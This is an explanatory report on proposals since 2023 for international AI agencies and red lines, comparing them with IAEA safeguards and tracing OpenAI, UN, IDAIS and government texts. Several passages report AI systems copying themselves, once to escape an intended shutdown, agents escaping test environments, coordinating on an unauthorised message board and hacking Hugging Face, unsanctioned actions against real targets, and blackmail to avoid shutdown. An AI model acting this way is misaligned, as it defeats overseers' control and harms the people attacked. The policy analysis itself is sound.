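# International bodies and red lines for judging dangerous AI capabilities: the proposals since 2023

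## Calls for an international AI agency and the United Nations' answer, 2023–2024

The companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and decide what to do about the results. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written on behalf of OpenAI, concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Since 2023, AI executives, scientists, UN officials and governments have proposed moving part of that decision outside the companies. Some want an international body, created by states, to judge when a model has become too dangerous. Others want states to agree on limits in advance. Any such scheme has to settle who sets the limit, who tests whether a model has crossed it, and what happens to a developer or country that crosses it.

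A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations, as do some governments' AI security institutes, such as the UK's. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability, such as real help in making a biological weapon, at which stricter rules or a halt should apply. A model that reaches a threshold may still go ahead under tighter conditions. A *red line* is a limit that nobody should ever cross. It may apply to what AI does, what it can do or what people use it for. *Verification* is an outsider's check that a state or company is keeping to a rule. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

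### OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

The best-known early call for an international AI authority came from OpenAI, which would itself be subject to it. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress for a new national agency to license the development of large models, Quartz reported. A week later Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

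They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for such efforts. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Its AI counterpart would have authority over any effort above a certain threshold, which might be based on capability or on resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed a system, and set how securely they had to guard it. The agency would focus on existential risk, while individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

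The founders suggested that the scheme might be practicable because tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way". A model's capabilities make it dangerous, but testing them requires access to the model. Outsiders can more easily count chips and measure electricity use. The founders also proposed that companies first adopt elements of the future agency's rules voluntarily, and that individual countries then write them into their own regulations.

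The post proposed exempting companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. The founders judged the risks of the systems then on the market to be in line with those of other internet technologies, so the authority would have had nothing to inspect at the time. They gave no figure for the threshold and did not propose who should set it, although that choice would decide which companies needed licences and audits.

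A second difficulty is that the post's proposal for slowing down would itself require some monitoring. The founders suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Later in the post they argued against trying to stop superintelligence, because that would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. But an organisation that enforces a limit on growth also has to find whoever is exceeding it. Limiting a few very large developers requires less monitoring than banning everyone, at least while frontier training is so expensive that only a few can afford it. The founders expected that to change, writing that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year and that the number of actors building it was rising rapidly.

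### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA, to which the proposed AI agency is compared, uses a system of declarations, measurements and inspections, called safeguards, to detect whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. It does not rule on whether a country has become dangerous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 legally requires each member without nuclear weapons to place all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under these safeguards.

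The state makes the first move. It declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles any. Operators then keep accounts much as a bank does, for each defined area of a plant, and close the books at intervals by measuring what is physically there. Inspectors compare the two:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

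The gap is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error, so inspectors ask whether it is larger than error can explain. They visit the plant, count and weigh items, take readings with radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, tamper-evident seals on containers and cameras in storage halls show whether anyone has moved material that should have stayed in place. In the 1990s the agency drew up an additional protocol, which each state may accept or decline. It gives inspectors wider access, including to places that the state has not declared as nuclear sites.

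The agency judges gaps in the accounts of nuclear material against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. The agency has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. Accounting alone cannot always detect such a loss, so the agency also needs seals and cameras. For example, a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

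In nuclear safeguards, the significant quantity determines how large a loss of material inspectors must be able to detect. It does not limit how much a state may hold, and a state may lawfully hold many tonnes of plutonium as long as it declares the material and lets inspectors check it. The capability threshold OpenAI proposed in 2023 would instead have marked the point at which inspection began, with safety standards still to be written for everything above it.

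If inspectors find that a state has broken its agreement, the director general reports to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to remedy the breach, and it reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The agency can withhold its technical help, but the Security Council decides on sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

North Korea's case went through every stage of this process. It brought a safeguards agreement into force in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. The IAEA's sample analysis suggested more reprocessing than North Korea had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which called on the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty.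 North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. When that deal collapsed at the end of 2002, North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. The Board referred the case again, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, days after the first North Korean nuclear test. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

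Inspectors in North Korea caught a false declaration in under a year, although their samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Enforcement failed, and the country built nuclear weapons anyway. An AI agency with excellent tests would have the same problem if its members could not agree on how to respond when a state refused to cooperate. Its task would also be harder, because an authority over frontier models would have to start with the United States and China, which lead in the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept full safeguards, and they open only the civilian facilities they choose to offer.

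### OpenAI's position since 2023

In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again said the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, especially one that could respond quickly as circumstances change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. The Independent on Saturday (2026) quoted him on whether AI needs regulation: "We obviously do, urgently". In May, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI supported a US-led global body with China as a member.

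Altman gave the fullest description in an opinion piece in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026. As quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a forum that would establish standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. He named the IAEA as a model, along with global aviation safety rules and international financial standards. He also wrote that the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", but the description doesn't include the inspections, compulsory audits and limits on deployment proposed in 2023. Members would have to follow the rules to get access to the technology, which would give the forum some leverage over countries that want American models, but much less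 over a company or country that can build its own.

OpenAI has become more open to slowing AI development. In 2023 its founders allowed for a cap on the rate of progress but treated stopping as both risky and close to impossible. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that the company had "long believed" there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate leading AI efforts, and that one of its goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when needed. In September Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He kept the exemption for smaller developers, proposing that national safety requirements bind only the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier.

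On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a US-led mechanism for making national and international frontier standards compatible, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reported the proposal alongside Washington's tentative talks with China, which included a possible hotline. Two days later, Altman briefed the UN Security Council. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported his case for common standards on testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and that companies should not train a model without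 a strong case that it will stay under human control.

OpenAI's position has therefore changed, though Altman still refers to the IAEA. In 2023 the company proposed an authority with its own powers to inspect future systems. In 2026 it wants governments to act on the systems now under development and agree on when to stop, but it leaves the checking to countries that share standards and compare results. The United States, its preferred leader for this effort, has not taken up the role. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the day before Altman spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. The article also notes that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their leaders first called for a slower pace.

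### Guterres's calls of June and July 2023

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea of an international AI agency three weeks after OpenAI's post. At a press conference on 12 June 2023, he was "favorable to the idea" of an agency modelled on the IAEA, according to Xinhua's report in China Daily, *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He added, in remarks that SBS carried, that his Secretariat could not set one up because "only member states can create it". The IAEA itself rests on a statute that governments negotiated and ratified, and its inspectors enter a country under an agreement that country has signed. A Secretary-General can convene and advise, and Guterres announced that he would appoint an advisory body.

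Guterres went further on 18 July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, convened by the United Kingdom. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and gave three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA carries out inspections, the aviation organisation writes standards that national authorities apply, and the climate panel assesses published research but has no authority over anyone. Guterres did not choose between them, although one task he had in mind for the entity, to "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", goes well beyond assessing research. He also acknowledged obstacles: powerful models were already available to the public, private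 companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace.

### The UN Advisory Body's report

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence began work on 26 October 2023 with a twelve-month mandate to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. The United Nations had chosen its 39 members from more than 2,000 nominees, and they came from 33 countries. They served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions did not bind any government. The body held 18 "deep dives" that drew on more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions, and regularly briefed member states. The United Nations (2024) released the body's final report on 19 September 2024.

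The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) found a "global governance deficit". It examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits, and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. It also found that the bodies writing technical standards had no agreed definitions for basic terms such as fairness, safety and transparency, which makes it hard to write a threshold that two countries would interpret the same way.

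They made seven recommendations. An independent scientific panel would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with extra reports when new risks emerged. Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year for a policy dialogue, where governments could voluntarily share serious incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems. A training network for officials and researchers, a global fund and a framework for training data were meant to widen access to the technology. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, focused on civilian uses, would support the other six. None of the recommendations provided for inspections of data centres or a power to halt training runs.

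The members wrote only briefly about an agency. They said their consultations had made clear that the case for a body with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers "has not been made thus far", and that member states had not shown much appetite for an expensive new organisation. They had also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. These are judgements about politics and cost. The members did not argue that verification was technically impossible, and they did not rule out an agency. They returned to the subject in a closing discussion headed "An international AI agency?"

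The report said that "such calculations may change" if risks became more acute and the stakes rose. Governing AI might then require more resources and authority than the report had proposed, including powers of monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency response. The report's summary does not define that condition by a measure such as a type of incident or a level of capability, or say who would decide that AI had met it. The scientific panel is the most likely source of a warning, since its mandate would include reports on emerging risks, but it would have to rely on what companies and governments chose to disclose.

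This caution is defensible, because an inspectorate has only the access that states grant it, and one founded without their support would have had little to do. But the members' own precedents are an argument against waiting. They observed that the modern international system came out of the world wars, and that increasingly powerful weapons led to the regimes that limit their spread. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima. If AI follows that pattern, states will create the agency only after the event it was supposed to prevent.

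The members made one practical suggestion on when a model is too dangerous. Among the proposed AI office's first-year tasks, they listed "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions" as an early priority for the policy dialogue. The General Assembly has since created both a scientific panel and a dialogue. The report contained no draft thresholds, and scientists and campaigners were the first to write some.

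## Red lines drafted by scientists and campaigners, 2024–2025

A group of Chinese and Western scientists wrote down five limits for AI six months before the UN Advisory Body published its report. They met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin began in October 2023.

### The Beijing statement

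The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants proposed five lines and said that later meetings would add to them. An AI system must not:

- be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", whether by making exact copies or by creating new systems of similar or greater ability;
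- "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence";
- "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or break the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm";
- be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four.

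The fifth red line helps keep the tests for the others reliable, because a model that can hide its abilities from examiners could cross any of those lines unnoticed.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, including Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Zeng Yi, then serving on the UN Advisory Body, also signed. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed too, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did. On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

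The signatories wanted governments to start with domestic rules, immediately requiring developers to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. National regulators would then adopt matching requirements, and international auditors would check whether each country's rules met the common standard. Countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. That penalty would not depend on the UN Security Council, but it would probably have the least effect on the United States and China, whose developers have very large domestic markets.

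Developers would have to show convincingly that a system will not cross a line, for instance through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They wanted researchers to turn the lines into measurable tests before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them, but proposed no measurements themselves, leaving others to decide how much power is undue and how much help is substantial.

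### The Venice statement

The third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that national authorities do most of the judging. Developers would have to show these authorities that no system they build or deploy will cross a red line such as those drafted in Beijing.

The scheme starts with early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories asked for safety cases because tests alone give only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model". Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff,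 systems and records would check its claims. A state could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that shut the model down safely if it ran outside the conditions assumed in its safety case.

An international body would bring the national authorities together. It would first ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and tripwires, which are agreed warning signs that trigger a response. Later it could set verification standards and use them to check that states were enforcing the safety framework at home, again with market access as the incentive.

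This body would mainly examine regulators, while the authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have inspected AI systems itself. States might accept the Venice design more readily because it would not need to send foreign inspectors into their laboratories. But it depends on each government being willing to rule against its own leading company. It also depends on methods for checking other states' claims, and the signatories said researchers still had to develop those methods.

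According to IDAIS's summary, participants at a fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The fifth statement, signed in London in 2026, addressed misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

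### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

By September 2025 the idea of AI red lines had spread well beyond computer science. On 22 September the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. Its organisers, working with 20 partners, were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley.

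The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched with more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The individuals included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign's website now lists more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's chief information security officer have signed as individuals. The organisations listed include Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

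The Call asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then. No such agreement existed in early December. On the same website, the organisers suggest more modest steps for the end of 2026 that would only begin negotiations. The UN General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting them, or a group of willing states could launch talks on a treaty.

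For enforcement, the organisers propose a treaty that would harmonise the rules, and national regulators that would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations. An international technical body modelled on organisations such as the IAEA could write standard auditing protocols and independently verify that systems from any company or country comply. They think the existing network of national AI security institutes could do part of this work. They also say any treaty should appoint an independent body to oversee its implementation. They do not say what access inspectors would have or what would happen to a state that refused inspection.

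### Limits on use, behaviour and capability

The lines in the two texts restrict different things. A limit on *use* binds people, such as a general who might delegate a launch decision. A limit on *behaviour* concerns what a system does, and a limit on *capability* concerns what it could do. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) separates the three, referring to unacceptable "applications, capabilities and behaviors". The Call's website has only uses and behaviours, and it explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which combines behaviour and capability. They need different evidence, as the table shows for the five Beijing lines and the Call's ten examples.

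| Limit | Text | Kind | What would show a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing nuclear launch decisions to AI | Global Call | Use | Orders and command procedures, which states keep secret |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Global Call | Use | Records of how the weapon selected its target |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Global Call | Use | Contracts, databases, officials' testimony |
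| Child sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of minors | Global Call | Use | The material itself, or chat records |
| Mass manipulation with superhuman persuasion | Global Call | Use and capability | Trials against expert human persuaders, plus proof of a real campaign |
| Posing as a human | Global Call | Use and behaviour | Conversations in which the system hid that it was AI |
| Undue power seeking | Beijing | Behaviour | Logs of a system gaining access, money or influence that its task did not need |
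| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Both | Capability | Trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't |
| Serious cyberattacks | Both | Capability | Successful attacks on realistic test networks without human help |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Both | Capability | A working copy, or a better successor, that a system made on its own |
| Deceiving designers or regulators about the other lines | Beijing | Capability | Repeated cases of a model doing what its examiners had ruled out |
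| Systems that nobody can shut down | Global Call | Capability | A failed shutdown drill |

Investigators could establish most crossings of the red lines on use without testing a model. They can trace behaviour in logs, but usually only after the event, and someone still has to interpret it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. That is clear evidence of bad behaviour, but whether any of those agents "unduly" increased its power is a matter of judgement.

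Capability tests can give a warning before anyone comes to harm, but their results still need a cut-off. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. A feasible protocol is still some way from a weapon, and nobody has decided whether a factor of 4.7 counts as "substantial" help.

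The two texts also differ on when a dangerous capability crosses a red line. For cyberattacks, the Beijing line applies as soon as a system can carry them out, while the Call's example prohibits only "uncontrolled release". A laboratory that built such a model without releasing it would cross the Beijing line but not the Call's. The Call is stricter on self-replication and would prohibit development as well as deployment.

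### The objection that the Call names no lines

The text of the Call contains no list of red lines. Its organisers present the ten on the website as examples and write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". An obvious objection is that governments could endorse the Call without giving anything up.

They reply that scientists and diplomats have to work out the definitions together in talks. They report that the campaign held six workshops in five countries in its first six months, and that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every one: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. They also point to specialist bodies that could draft red lines in their own fields. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons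 began listing possible misuses of AI in March 2026.

The reply makes sense as a way to build a coalition. States would renegotiate any text the campaigners wrote, and some signatories would not have joined the Call if it had set a precise threshold. But agreeing on six topics does not settle where the limit lies in each. Hardly any government would defend AI that helps terrorists make nerve gas, but governments would disagree about how much help is too much and whose test counts. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that the placement of red lines will remain contentious even with good verification.

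The organisers cite company safety policies as evidence that work on defining red lines has begun. They quote OpenAI's commitment to halt development of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. But red lines were supposed to be permanent, and this halt ends once the safeguards are ready, which makes it a capability threshold.

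### Has AI crossed the line against self-replication?

Nine months after the Beijing statement, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that AI had crossed one of the statement's red lines. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, two open models that anyone can download and run. They ran ten trials in which they instructed each model to replicate itself, and counted a success when a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five trials and Qwen in nine. OpenAI and Google had rated their own, stronger models at the lowest risk level for self-replication.

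The Fudan team extended the test the following year. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported that 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves at least once, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers mainly chose open models because a copy of a closed one would stop working if its company switched off the servers it depends on. For a company testing its own closed model, the question therefore includes whether the model could get hold of its own weights, the file of numbers that makes it work.

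A post on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, described the first test as rather trivial, since it consisted mostly of routine computer work that language models already did well. The post also objected to the small number of trials and compared the result with a stricter standard from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Under that standard, a system must also earn money and use it to obtain more computing power, and the Fudan systems did neither. The post nonetheless accepted that the systems had made working copies of themselves.

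The Beijing red line concerns what a system is "able to" do, so one genuine success is enough to show that ability, even in a study of only ten trials. The study is a poor guide to how often Llama would succeed, because five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 81 percent.

The wording of the line causes more trouble because it requires "explicit human approval and assistance". The researchers ordered the Fudan models to copy themselves, which amounts to explicit approval, but did not assist them. The scientists in Beijing did not say whether a system with approval but no assistance breaches the line. The Call's version mentions only human authorisation, so it would seem to permit a copy made to order. Yet it also prohibits systems "capable of" unauthorised copying, and a model that can copy itself on request presumably has most of the skill needed to do it unasked.

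AISI defines self-replication differently, as a model creating copies of itself without an explicit prompt. By that standard, the ten trials with each model in 2024 don't count. But in their 2025 paper, Pan and colleagues reported cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without instructions. Nine months later, AISI wrote that there was no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The Fudan researchers had constructed the shutdown scenario, so the disagreement may be about what counts as spontaneous.

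The institute's own benchmark, RepliBench (2025), tests the separate skills a model would need to spread across the internet. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025 two frontier models had passed 60 percent. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to establish copies and keep them running. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence undetected. The tasks are also simplified, so a score of 60 percent does not mean that a model would succeed 60 percent of the time in real conditions.

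Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported in May 2026 that a third group, the American organisation Palisade Research, had observed models breaking into other computers and copying themselves there. Palisade called this the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication. It could do so only because its definition included the break-in, which was not part of the Fudan test. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* pointed out that the target computers had weak defences and that the researchers had told the agents which ones to attack.

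The red line may have been crossed in December 2024, in May 2026 or not yet, depending on whose definition applies. No institution had the authority to choose a definition. IDAIS is a series of meetings, and AISI can publish its findings but has no power over Meta or Alibaba. A ruling in December 2024 would have come too late to contain the two models, because the companies had released them months earlier and nobody could recall the downloaded copies. The scientists in Beijing had tried to avoid this problem by placing the burden of proof on developers, but no law required Meta or Alibaba to meet it. In July 2025 Xudong Pan, first author on both Fudan papers, signed the Shanghai statement, which called for an international body to coordinate verification.

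### Self-improvement with permission

The same Beijing line also bars AI systems from improving themselves, including by creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, but again only without human approval and assistance. Exempting work that humans approve and assist probably seemed safe in 2024. Since then, the leading laboratories have deliberately put their models to work on AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

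OpenAI's researchers chose to hand those tasks to agents, so humans had approved the work. If approving a research programme once is enough, the red line forbids very little, because a laboratory could automate the whole process of building a successor without crossing it. If people have to approve every step, the line would rule out the long chains of experiments that agents run by themselves, which are much of the reason for using agents. The requirement for human assistance could be stricter still, because agents finish some tasks unaided, although an afternoon's research is much less than building a new model. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves its models, so people were still doing much of the work.

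On the strictest reading of "able to", a system that could build a better successor without help would cross the line even if its developer always insisted on approving the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a goal close to that, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Call's version, which prohibits systems capable of significantly improving themselves without authorisation, raises the same problem. Neither text specifies whose approval counts. If a laboratory's own staff can approve the work, the company that wants the stronger model also decides whether building it is allowed.

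## What governments have proposed and signed, 2025–2026

Governments first promised to develop shared thresholds for dangerous AI at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen months before campaigners launched the Global Call. The European Union and ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, undertook to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The day before, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them.

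By the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, about a dozen companies had published safety policies. Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its models had reached them. Ministers had not agreed on shared thresholds, and the summit's declaration contained none. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

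In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies similar to those its advisers had recommended a year earlier. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It assesses existing research in an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all member states can discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners.

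The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. According to the summary by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. It also found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. At that pace, the capacity would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's evidence.

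Shorter briefs let the panel respond faster. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the panel published a brief in September on the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about two months earlier. The brief described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into the platform. The panel can explain such an incident to governments, but it has no power to demand a company's records, test a model before release or order anyone to withdraw one.

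The Global Dialogue cannot rule on a model either. Its first session brought all 193 member states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Guterres later noted that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. Diplomats seeking red lines therefore have to persuade many governments that are more worried about being left without the technology than about its safety. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 and currently has no mandate to meet after that.

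### The texts of autumn 2026

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its test environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). By that test, OpenAI's agents were already too powerful in July. Türk had no authority over OpenAI, but he urged the countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines.

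Governments and the UN then put forward four main proposals between 21 September and 23 November. None contains a numerical or otherwise testable limit.

| Proposal | Who would set the limit | Who would test | What would follow a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian-Finnish call, 21 September | Unspecified; a new institution might set standards | Independent evaluators, before release | The institution would convene states |
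| Singapore's framework convention, 26 September | States, in negotiations yet to begin | Unspecified, but before deployment | Unspecified "mechanisms to intervene" |
| Paris Call, 9 November | National authorities for safety standards; nobody for a shared limit | Developers, with independent evaluators | Developers could shut the model down, with no agreed trigger |
| Guterres's framework, 23 November | States, within a year | Independent evaluators, not yet named | Unspecified |

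### The Norwegian-Finnish call

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president and prime minister led the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They wanted companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

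That last clause comes closer than anything else governments have signed to having an international body judge dangerous capabilities. A finding about a model would lead directly to a meeting of states, without weeks of argument over whether the problem deserved one. A government would also find it harder to ignore a warning about one of its own companies.

But the signatories left out almost everything that would make the meeting effective. They did not say who would set the thresholds or who would decide that a model had crossed one. Companies would have to report their test results or give the institution access to their models, but the call requires neither. The signatories also did not say whether the developer would have to pause while states deliberated, or what the states could decide. The IAEA's Board can at least find a country in breach and report it to the Security Council. Under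 the Norwegian-Finnish wording, governments could meet without reaching agreement while the company released the model.

The institution would also "enable" verification, which might mean anything from publishing methods to sending inspectors. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described the call as seeking binding government oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the call. Even the testing it describes as mandatory would have to be required by national law.

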